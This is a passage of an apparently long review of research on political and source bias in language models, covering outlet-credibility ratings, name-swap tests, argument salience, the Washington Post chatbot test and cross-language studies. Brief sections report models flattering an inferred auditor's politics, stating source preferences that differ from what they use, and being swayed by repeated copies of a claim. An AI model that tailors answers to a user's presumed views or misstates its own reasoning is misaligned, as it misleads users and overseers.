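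*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) ran a similar test on Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, using 27 American and 20 German outlets. It compared the models' ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check and with surveys that report each political camp's opinion separately. All three models agreed closely with Media Bias/Fact Check and less closely with the public. Their ratings of American outlets were nearest to centre-left opinion, while the pattern for German outlets was more mixed.

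The closer match with experts isn't necessarily progress, because the sample was much smaller and the researchers used a single expert source, whose ratings the models may have read in training. A model that has memorised the ratings will match them without assessing the outlets. GPT-OSS named AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8 percent of its explanations. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which tests how models that process both images and text rate eight outlets, treats a match with Media Bias/Fact Check as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that the rating is right. That seems the sensible way to read all of these correlations.

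### Changing only the name

A model that picks a Reuters article over one from Fox News may be responding to the outlet's name, the reporting, the prose or the opinion expressed. A researcher can isolate the effect of the name by changing only the stated source of a text. Any consistent difference in the model's scores must then come from the name.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Grok 2 and Mistral Large rate a statement differently depending on who is said to have written it. The models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, from lockdowns to the war in Gaza. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the other nine attributed the statement to "a person", to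 a person from China, France or the United States, to an unnamed language model, or to one of the four models.

When no author was named, average agreement was above 90 percent for every pairing of writer and judge. All four models gave lower scores when the statements were attributed to "a person from China". Across the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), scores from DeepSeek R1, the only Chinese model in the test, fell the most, by 24.4 percentage points. Grok 2's scores fell by 14.2 points and o3-mini's by 2.6. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant.

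DeepSeek's agreement with an argument for recognising Taiwan as independent was 85 percent when the argument was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanations suggest that the score fell because a Chinese author would be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok 2's agreement with a case for universal public health care fell from 95 percent to 0 when the case was attributed to an American, on the grounds that the proposal didn't fit the American system.

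Germani and Spitale think the models infer what the stated author would be expected to believe and then judge the text from that position. They do not think hostility to Chinese people is the cause, and the Gaza results support this view, since DeepSeek agreed slightly more with those statements when they were attributed to a Chinese author. Changing the attribution isolates the effect of the name, but a name can matter for reasons other than trust. The effect would still be harmful in an assistant that weighs political statements, because the assistant would give a Chinese dissident's statements less credit when they depart from the views it expects.

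*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to real news. The researchers took 3,855 events from AllSides, each covered by one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and had 12 models choose one article per event. They hid the outlets' names, showed them or swapped them between articles. Names strongly influenced larger models such as GPT-4.1-Mini but had little effect on the smallest ones. Showing the names increased the models' skew against right-leaning articles, but models would still choose such an article if it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Some of the left lean in citation audits could therefore come from outlets' reputations rather than the articles' content.

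Telling models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Khan and colleagues also checked whether the rankings simply reflected how often each outlet appeared alongside the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. In ten collections of training text, Fox News appeared with the phrase often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high.

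Better evidence on recent models comes from a study of searches for products, hotels and scholarly papers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on pairs of items that differed by a single requirement, and looked at the cases where a model selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a site the model tended to favour and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the typical model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent when the sites were reversed. Putting a favoured site's name on an unchanged item also made models select it more often. The same may well be true of news, but the study did not include any.

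Names don't always affect models this much. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people were more likely to accept fallacious arguments labeled as written by a human, alone or with AI help. The labels had little effect on most models. One possible reason is that a model can find a fallacy in the text, but can't determine from the text alone which of three articles is best, so it may rely on reputation.

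### When documents disagree

An assistant that searches the web will sometimes find two pages that contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied how models handle such conflicts, using invented facts and sources so that models could not rely on memory or a real newspaper's reputation. For example, a table from a fictional civil registry might give a fictional woman one nationality, and a table from a fictional newspaper another. The researchers built 7,440 of these conflicts and measured how much naming the sources changed the probability a model assigned to each answer.

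Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and found that they had similar preferences. Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. An editor checking someone's date of birth might start with the same ranking, but it is more questionable in politics, where the government is often a party to the dispute. In a story about conditions at the border, for instance, it would favour the border agency's account over a migrant's. Schuster and colleagues themselves warn that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes the more credible source.

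Repetition overturned the ranking. When the table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's table appeared once, all 13 models switched to the social media user, although the second copy contained nothing new. When a single copy was attributed to two social media users, the models stayed with the government. The number of copies therefore mattered far more than the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Further training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent.

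This preference for repeated claims could help networks of campaign sites like those that assistants cited in 2026, since posting one claim on ten sites is easy. Honest journalism could cause the same problem if dozens of newspapers print one wire report and a model favours it over a conflicting account that a local reporter published once. However, the models in this experiment chose between short tables without reasoning step by step, so the effect may be smaller in a current assistant that reads whole articles.

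### What models say and what they use

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, then compared the replies with the sources the models had followed. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was stronger but in the same direction. In 38, it was the reverse. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the match between stated and actual preferences varied widely. When asked, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news accounts with fewer followers on X, but it favoured those with more followers when choosing between stories.

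The gap between how a model rates sources and which ones it uses can be wider in a live product. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a study of ChatGPT's web search, reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT about leading politicians, it repeatedly opened Wikipedia but rarely cited it and usually classed it as untrustworthy. Someone who looked only at ChatGPT's ratings or citations would underestimate how often it opened Wikipedia.

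Ratings like those Yang and Menczer collected show what a model has learned about an outlet's reputation. They aren't enough to predict which sources the assistant will read or cite, because that also depends on the search results and what the pages contain.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Models can also judge a source by its text rather than its reputation. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, published in July 2026, researchers at Ghent University had four models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of government in many countries. Each model rated one article at a time on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour.

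The researchers based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy and divided it into eight parts. An article should cover significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, take no side, use factual and unpersuasive language, and separate facts from opinions. It should also keep an even tone and avoid exaggerating fringe views, presenting seriously contested claims as fact, or using judgemental words.

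The judge models had different backgrounds. Grok 4 belongs to the family of models that writes Grokipedia, and Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The judges also included a Chinese model from DeepSeek and a European one from Mistral.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated neutral | Wikipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% |
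| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Average | 61.0% | 70.3% |

All four judges, even Grok, rated Wikipedia as neutral more often than Grokipedia. But the choice of judge mattered much more than the choice of encyclopedia. DeepSeek called Grokipedia neutral more than twice as often as Claude called Wikipedia neutral.

The comparison uses Wikipedia's own standard, which is an obvious weakness because Wikipedia's editors have spent two decades writing to it. The researchers reply that the standard is widely understood and that Grokipedia offers no alternative. Most of the standard's eight parts concern wording, and xAI would find it hard to defend judgemental language in an encyclopedia. The main disagreement is about proportion, because Elon Musk objects to the sources Wikipedia uses to measure it. The definition does not specify what coverage should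 be proportionate to, so the judges have to rely on their training, which probably included a great deal of Wikipedia.

To check whether the definition had favoured Wikipedia, the researchers removed it and repeated the test on 100 pairs. About 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same, and only about 4 percent switched between favourable and unfavourable. The definition's wording evidently mattered little, but the judges may apply much the same standard of neutrality without being given a definition. Grok's verdict against its own encyclopedia is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models' ratings tend to match one another whether or not they match experts' ratings, and no human raters checked these results.

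The differences within each encyclopedia are more convincing. The researchers scored each politician on nine dimensions, using experts' assessments of their party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, by 0.22 points on the scale for each standard deviation to the right. Wikipedia had no significant slant on economics, but it was slightly more favourable to politicians whose parties supported LGBT equality (0.08 points) or immigration (0.04 points).

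If the borrowed definition were unfair to Grokipedia's style, it would lower the ratings for politicians of every party, not put right-wing politicians ahead. The judges can't simply have mistaken neutral articles about right-wing politicians for praise, because then the same pattern should have appeared on Wikipedia. The definition is therefore good enough to show that the two encyclopedias lean in different directions, though we can't use it to determine which is more neutral overall.

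## How answers divide emphasis between opposing arguments

An answer can mention both sides and get every fact right but still favour one side by giving it more room, putting it first or rebutting only its opponents. A checklist of viewpoints would not detect this. Four judge models rated whole Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles as neutral or biased, but such ratings don't show what in the text produced them.

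In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) use the term "argument salience" for how an answer divides emphasis between arguments. They measured it by splitting answers into individual arguments and counting the words in each.

### How to measure emphasis

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan started from an existing list of 243 key arguments on 28 debate topics, such as capital punishment, cannabis and school uniforms. In July and August 2026 they asked eight models a plain question about each topic, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?" The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Each model answered every question five times under each of six length conditions: limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and no limit. Gemma and Gemini refused some questions about prostitution or choosing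 a baby's sex, which left 6,645 answers to analyse.

An LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked whether each answer asserted each argument listed for its topic, raised it only to dismiss it, or left it out. Two people independently made 200 of the same decisions. The judge agreed with one of them on 93.5 percent and with the other on 93 percent, while the two people agreed with each other on 90.5 percent. All three agreement rates were lowest for dismissals, at about 80 percent.

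One of the study's three main measures is coverage, the share of the listed arguments that an answer asserts. No model averaged more than 58.4 percent, even when answers could run to 1,000 words, so every model included some arguments and left out others.

Priority measures which arguments remain when the answer has to be short. An argument is "core" for a model if, at every limit from 50 to 200 words, at least three of the model's five answers assert it. It is "contextual" if it meets that standard at only some of these limits, "marginal" if it appears but never meets the standard, and "absent" if it never appears. These categories score 3, 2, 1 and 0. If a model's answers include the risk of executing an innocent person at every limit but mention deterrence only at 200 words, the first argument is core and the second contextual.

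Elaboration is the share of an answer's words that goes to each argument. The difficulty is that one phrase can serve several arguments, so the study divides shared words equally:

Words credited to an argument = its own words + (words in each shared phrase ÷ number of arguments sharing it)

Suppose an answer about limiting asylum claims reads: "Asylum caps separate families and endanger refugees. Some argue caps save money." The formula counts the words in each argument, leaving out connecting words such as "and" and hedges such as "some argue". The first sentence makes two arguments that share the words "Asylum caps", so each gets one of those words plus two of its own, for a total of three. The argument about money also gets three, "caps save money". Each argument therefore takes up 25 percent of the 12-word answer. Two of the three arguments are against caps, so the case against gets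 50 percent and the case for gets 25. The hedge makes the case for caps sound even weaker, which the word count doesn't measure.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also recorded which side's argument came first and how the division of space changed when they left out dismissed arguments. If the invented answer went on to call the savings trivial, the judge would class the argument about money as dismissed. That argument's words would still count towards elaboration, but the case for caps would have no asserted argument left.

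### What eight models emphasised

The study compares topics on two scales. The social scale runs from libertarian (favouring personal freedom) to authoritarian (favouring order, tradition and collective norms). The economic scale runs from left (a larger role for the state) to right (freer markets). Arguments on the libertarian or left side count as positive and the others as negative, so a score of zero means the two sides balance.

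All eight models leaned libertarian and left on all three measures. Priority scores averaged +0.30 on the social scale and +0.18 on the economic scale, while elaboration scores averaged +0.23 and +0.31.

These scores need a correction because the list is slightly uneven. It has 89 libertarian arguments and 83 authoritarian ones, and 41 on the economic left against 36 on the right. A model that treated every argument alike would score +0.040 on the social scale and +0.063 on the economic scale. The table shows how far each model's economic score was above or below +0.063.

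| Model, tested July–August 2026 | Coverage | Priority | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.075 | +0.055 | +0.191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.102 | +0.116 | +0.314 |
| GPT-4o | +0.162 | +0.157 | +0.373 |
| Grok 4 | −0.048 | +0.026 | +0.098 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.179 | +0.159 | +0.280 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | +0.167 | +0.174 | +0.278 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.181 | +0.146 | +0.254 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.121 | +0.099 | +0.202 |

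Grok 4 is the exception. Its uncorrected score for economic coverage was about +0.015, which leans left but is to the right of the list. So every model leaned left on every measure before the correction, but not after it. Grok 4's other two economic scores exceeded the starting point by less than one standard deviation across its repeated answers, so its economic lean may be due to chance. On the social scale, it leaned libertarian as clearly as the other models.

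The order of arguments also favored the libertarian side on social topics, where 62.5 percent of answers opened with a libertarian argument, from 55.1 percent for Gemma to 67.6 percent for GPT-4o. A possible tendency to begin with the case for whatever the question proposes can't explain this result. The libertarian side proposes a change in 10 of the 19 social topics, so that tendency alone would produce about 53 percent.

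A tendency to start with the case for the proposal could explain why 57.3 percent of answers on economic topics opened with the left's argument. The left is the proposing side in six of the nine economic topics, so a model that always did this would open with the left's argument 67 percent of the time. The economic figure is therefore weak evidence of any political lean.

On social topics, models also dismissed the argument they opened with more often when it was authoritarian (9.6 percent of the time) than when it was libertarian (2.0 percent). Excluding dismissed arguments moved all eight models' results further towards the libertarian side. The effect was smaller on economic topics, and slightly reversed for Claude and Grok.

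None of these measures records which side an answer recommends. A model that divided its arguments evenly would score as balanced even if it ended every answer by recommending the same side's policy. Sentences that gave the answer's own conclusion made up between 10 percent (Grok 4) and 23 percent (Qwen3.7-Plus) of the words.

### Who set the ends of the spectrum

The scores also depend on who chose the arguments and assigned them to sides. The list comes from *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020), part of an IBM Research project to summarise large debates. One professional debater had ten minutes per side to list possible arguments on each topic, then merged similar ones and kept up to seven per side that ordinary contributors seemed most likely to raise.

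The researchers compared the resulting 378 points, all written by one debater, with arguments by paid online contributors. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) had collected about 30,000 of these arguments from 280 people on 71 topics. Bar-Haim and colleagues used the 28 topics that also appeared on a debating website. The contributors' arguments determined which points stayed on the list, because the researchers dropped 135 points that matched fewer than three of them.

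The debater did well, since 72.5 percent of the contributed arguments clearly matched at least one point. The list is therefore a fair summary of what people tend to say, but not necessarily of the best arguments each side could make. An answer gets no credit for a strong argument that few contributors thought of. The correction for the list's imbalance adjusts for the number of arguments on each side, not their quality.

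Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, two of the models under test, assigned the political poles. They agreed on 27 of the 28 topics on the social scale and 24 on the economic scale, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan checked every label they kept. The labels mostly follow from the definitions, so there is little sign that the models biased them. But the two scales don't match the division between American parties. Defending gun ownership or homeschooling counts as libertarian, although both are conservative causes in the United States, and subsidising space exploration counts as left, although many Republicans support it.

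"Libertarian and left" therefore doesn't mean "Democratic", and the topics make it hard to translate one into the other. Only nine of the 28 concern economics, and none is about immigration, abortion, climate change or tax rates. Several involve drastic proposals, such as abandoning marriage, while common compromises, such as ending arrests of cannabis users but keeping sales illegal, match neither side.

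### The Washington Post's test

In a test published in June 2026, the Washington Post asked six models questions closer to American party politics, taken from an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The questions covered subjects such as taxes on the wealthy, the death penalty and the Citizens United ruling on corporate spending in elections. The Post told each model to write no more than 30 words, at the level of a ninth-grade student, and not to give "the essay" a title.

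A reporter then marked each answer by hand as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, classify the repeated answers. It agreed with the reporter in 98 percent of cases, and the results stayed fairly stable. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results by model version:

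| Model, tested in 2026 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and introducing single-payer health care, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, usually leaned left. Gemini presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers, including one on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, which counted in its favour under the Post's classification.

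Anthropic replied that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. OpenAI, which has a content partnership with the Post, said after publication that it could not replicate the findings.

Someone outside the company could. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results with the Post's instructions. The post's author then removed parts of the set-up one after another:

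| Set-up | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last step kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquest, which few Republicans support. Opposing conquest is hardly a sign of left-wing bias. The rule is a reasonable way to find questions that are still disputed, but it is another choice about the ends of the spectrum. The main criticism doesn't depend on this rule, because GPT-5.5's share had already fallen from about 80 to 34 percent on the full set of questions.

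The word limit is an obvious cause, since 30 words leave little room for a second side. The word "essay" may be another. Further tests suggested that it prompts a model to argue for one position, although the differences were within the margin of error. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan used nearly the same instructions, including the one about the essay's title, so even the answers they collected with no length limit may also be more one-sided than those users normally get.

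Other studies have found that political tests are sensitive to details like these. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open models and found that prompt wording and answer format could change a model's measured position, so running a political questionnaire once is unreliable. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right when told that the user was a conservative Republican. The study concludes that the models were accommodating the user, which a fixed ideology would not explain. If so, a test that gives no information about the user may partly measure the model's guess about who runs such tests.

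In the LessWrong experiment, 81.1 percent of GPT-5.5's answers included arguments from both sides once the instructions and fringe questions were removed. But when two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, graded the same answers more strictly, they found at least some preference for the left in 72.6 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 included both sides in every answer, yet 29.5 percent of its answers still showed such a preference. These grades depend on language models' judgement of tone and weight, so they are less certain than a count of which sides appear. They suggest that most of the slant in ordinary answers is in the emphasis, which the Post's method could not detect.

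### How one company's models can look both slanted and balanced

In October 2025, OpenAI's five-axis test found little or no bias in how its models, including GPT-5, answered neutral and mildly slanted questions. GPT-5.5 is newer and may behave differently, but the two tests could produce this contrast even with the same model.

Much of the difference is in the questions. The Post mostly asked whether the country should adopt a policy, which encourages a model to take a side. OpenAI included questions that call for an explanation, or that barely sound political, such as "Are young moms happy?" The Post also tested the models through the interface for software developers, with its own instructions as the system prompt, which is unlike how people use ChatGPT.

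Scoring matters just as much. The Post counted how many answers left out one side, while OpenAI's grader rated how serious the bias was from 0 to 1. Suppose 80 of 100 answers omit the conservative case, and a grader gives each of those 0.1 and the other 20 a zero. The average is 0.08, close to the unbiased end of the scale, yet the Post would report that 80 percent of the answers were left-leaning. Both figures would be correct, but neither shows how often ChatGPT leaves out the conservative case in everyday use. The 34 percent that GPT-5.5 reached without special instructions is probably closer to that rate, though the questions behind it include some fringe positions.

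### Whether emphasis follows the evidence

The most serious objection to all these studies is that unequal emphasis may be correct, because giving equal space to a poorly supported case would be false balance. The Decoder notes that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. The LessWrong post gives the example of tariffs. Ample evidence shows that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans opposed them until recently. A model whose answers include this evidence will look left-leaning because the Republican Party changed its position.

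*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that models trained to be harmless and honest are bound to lean left. It also treats the number of studies that find a left lean as convincing evidence that the lean exists. Their agreement is some evidence, but the studies are less independent than their number suggests. For instance, the Post adapted its instructions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and so did Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan.

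Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan accept that their method can't settle the matter, since it measures how much emphasis an argument gets, not whether it is sound. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* treats two things as failures of neutrality: attributing claims unevenly, and presenting strongly and weakly supported claims as equivalent. Measuring emphasis can help detect the first, but it may penalise a model for avoiding the second.

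The objection applies to some arguments more than others. On capital punishment, the list includes the claim that executions save the state money. Studies in several American states have found that death penalty cases cost more than comparable cases without it, which is a good reason for a model to give that claim less weight. The evidence on deterrence is less clear. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that existing studies did not show whether the death penalty raised, lowered or had no effect on the murder rate. That counts against the list's claim that executions prevent crime, but equally against the opposing claim that they don't. The list also includes the arguments that killing by the state is wrong in principle and that death is a proportionate punishment for some crimes, and no study could justify giving one of these more space than the other.

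The Post's questions are also mostly about values. In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall say their topics tend to involve value-laden trade-offs. Evidence about revenue or investment might justify giving one side of the tax question more space, but it can't by itself support GPT-5.5's conclusion that taxes on the wealthy should go up.

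An experiment on truthfulness seems at first to support the objection. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which give text scores that developers can use to train an assistant. They trained the models on four datasets of true and false statements, mostly about science and everyday facts, after removing the little political content they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size.

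The experiment shows that models can lean politically after training on facts, but it doesn't show that the facts justify the lean. The pattern across topics doesn't fit well with the explanation that the truth leans left. The models favoured the left on labor unions and the right on taxation and the death penalty, all subjects on which people disagree largely about values. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the political statements, so it may have worded one side's more persuasively. Fulay and colleagues found that simple word patterns in the training data mostly didn't explain the lean, so its cause remains unknown.

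The salience study offers some evidence that the facts alone don't determine how models divide emphasis. The research on austerity is the same whichever model describes it, yet GPT-4o's economic lean in elaboration was nearly four times Grok 4's after the correction, so they can't both have matched their emphasis to the evidence. GPT-5.5's answers also changed when the LessWrong author deleted the Post's instructions, although the evidence on health care stayed the same. A model limited to 30 words could be defended for keeping only the best-supported argument about tariffs, but that defense doesn't work for a question about what the country ought to value.

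Researchers could test the objection more directly with the data that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan have released. They would sort the 243 arguments into claims that evidence can support and claims about values, then calculate each model's lean separately for the two groups. They would also need experts to rate how strong the evidence is for the claims in the first group. The claims about values would not need this rating, because differences in evidence could not explain why a model gave more space to one side's principles than to the other's.

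## How the midpoint moves between languages and countries

In the Washington Post's test, endorsing single-payer health care counted as a left-leaning answer. The label makes sense in the United States, where Democrats disagree about the idea and most Republicans reject it. In Britain, the National Health Service has provided tax-funded care since 1948, and every government since, Labour or Conservative, has kept it. A British politician's support for it therefore reveals little about their party. Someone who scored British answers on the American scale could find left-wing bias in a plain description of how British health care works.

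Parties in other countries combine issues differently, so moving the centre of the scale wouldn't solve the problem. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used Swedish parties' answers to online voting quizzes. When one quiz asked about introducing a third legal gender, the Social Democrats, Sweden's main centre-left party, and the nationalist Sweden Democrats completely disagreed with the idea, while the Center Party, which favours business, completely agreed. On an American scale, the Social Democrats' answer to this question would place them on the right.

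### A line drawn from the model's own texts

Researchers can build a scale from each model's own writing instead of using an existing one. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. The models came from nine developers in five countries and were in use in early 2026. Many were smaller versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. For each combination of model, language and topic, the researchers requested ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral, which came to about 74,000 in total.

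The three kinds of request differed by only a word or two. A request supporting a position might be for a news article about climate change "supporting environmental policies". A request for the opposite case used a word such as "opposing" instead, and a neutral request used a word such as "regarding".

The researchers then converted every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. From the 20 one-sided passages, a simple statistical classifier learned which numbers distinguish the case for from the case against. Applied to a neutral passage, it gives a probability *p* that the passage belongs with the case for, and the score is:

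Score = 2*p* − 1

A neutral passage that resembles both sides equally has a *p* of 0.5 and scores 0. A passage with a *p* of 0.7 scores +0.4, which means it is closer to the case in favor. The neutral point is the average score of the ten neutral passages. The researchers used three embedding programs, put their scores on a common scale and averaged them.

With this method, nobody has to decide which side is left or right. But the neutral point shows only where a text is relative to the model's own two cases, not whether the text is fair. If a model argues against immigration more weakly in Thai than in English, the line between its two cases changes, and identical neutral texts could get different scores in the two languages.

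The models also had to argue for and against "medical services" and "urban mobility", which few people oppose, so the ends of the spectrum on these topics don't match any real political camps.

### Language mattered more than the choice of model

| Source of variation in the scores | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
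| Topic | 3.1% | 26% |
| Model, alone or in combination | 1.4% | 12% |
| Different prompts for the same model, language and topic | 88.0% | – |

Most of the variation, 88 percent, was between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic. These passages came from ten prompts that varied in wording, genre (such as a news article or a report) and the aspect of the topic they asked about. Chance explains little of this variation, since the share hardly changed when the researchers regenerated the neutral passages for five models with a setting that removes most randomness.

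The other 12 percent is systematic. Language accounts for 62 percent of that part and the model for 12 percent, so the language a user wrote in mattered about five times as much as which of the 11 models they used. The next table gives the average neutral point of all 11 models. Zero is the average for that topic across the 16 languages, and positive numbers are closer to the case in favor.

| Topic | English | Closest to the case for | Closest to the case against |
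|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | +0.52 | Arabic, +0.71 | Japanese, −0.96 |
| Gender | +0.23 | Russian, +0.47 | Hindi, −0.57 |
| Immigration | −0.45 | French, +0.47 | English, −0.45 |
| Climate change | +0.28 | Turkish, +0.37 | Indonesian, −0.54 |
| Public transport | −0.23 | Chinese, +0.81 | Portuguese, −0.42 |

No language leaned the same way on every topic. English texts were closer to the case against immigration than texts in any other language, but they fell on the favourable side for democracy and climate change. A developer therefore can't correct for language by adding a fixed amount to every English or Chinese score.

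The pattern was similar across models. The average of any ten predicted the eleventh fairly well (mean correlation 0.61), so switching to another company's assistant would not remove the differences between languages.

Such differences might be defensible if the models were adapting to local opinion. Amayuelas and colleagues tested this using the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. They found no statistically significant match on any of the 11 topics they could compare. With only 16 languages, they could easily have missed a weak match, but there is no evidence yet that the models are adapting in this way.

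### Translated prompts and human raters

All 11 models received the same translated prompts, so part of the shared pattern may come from the translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the short phrases that make up the prompts, once per language. Another model checked 1,770 of these translations and gave 88.9 percent its top score for matching the English. The single words that tell a model which side to take, such as "supporting", were translated least reliably, and mistakes in them matter most.

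The researchers estimated how much such a mistake could matter by comparing synonyms within one language. Replacing "about" with a word such as "regarding" moved the neutral point by 0.163 on average, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could therefore explain much of the language effect, but to explain all of it, a new translation would have to move the neutral point much more than a synonym does. Nobody has repeated the study with a second set of translations.

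Three people also rated neutral passages in English, Spanish, Greek and Russian without seeing the scores. On single passages, their ratings correlated with the scores at only 0.31 to 0.37, while the two English raters' ratings correlated with each other at 0.64. The correlation with the scores was higher for topic averages, at 0.51 to 0.77. The method is therefore useful for comparing averages but unreliable for scoring a single answer.

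The researchers also graded the passages for and against each position with Anthropic's paired-prompt method. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rated 14.5 percent of 12,318 pairs uneven. Uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60 to 75 percent of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82 percent on every other topic. In uneven pairs, the side in favor of the position got better help 11.5 times as often as the side against it. On these three topics, the side in favor is mostly that of the American left.

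The total depends heavily on which model grades the pairs. On a subset that both models graded, Gemini rated 14.1 percent of pairs uneven and GPT-5.4 mini only 2.8 percent. Their ratings matched on which topics were worst and which side benefited, so those findings are more reliable than the percentage. On climate change, lopsided evidence may justify some of the unevenness.

### The middle of Swedish politics

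Bruinsma and colleagues compared six models with Sweden's political parties. Between July 30 and August 12, 2026, a few weeks before the country's parliamentary election, they gave the models writing tasks in Swedish, such as speeches, policy briefs and social media posts. They combined 107 issues with 77 tasks and three versions of each prompt (neutral, favourable and unfavourable), which came to 148,302 requests across the six models. Most of the issues came from the voting quizzes, so the researchers knew where all eight parties in parliament stood on them.

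The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the version of GPT that OpenAI offered for chat. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each text on a five-point scale from entirely for the proposal to entirely against it. Human coders had not finished their check when the study came out.

All six models were, on average, closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were too small to be statistically significant. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape". An earlier American study with a similar method found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.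 Bruinsma and colleagues suggest the results differ because Swedish politics as a whole is further to the left than American politics on matters such as taxes and welfare.

But a model can end up in the middle without being balanced. Each party's answer counts as −2, −1, +1 or +2, while a neutral text counts as 0. A model that wrote only neutral texts would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever that party's politics. GPT came close to this. On 77 of the 107 issues, most of its texts were neutral.

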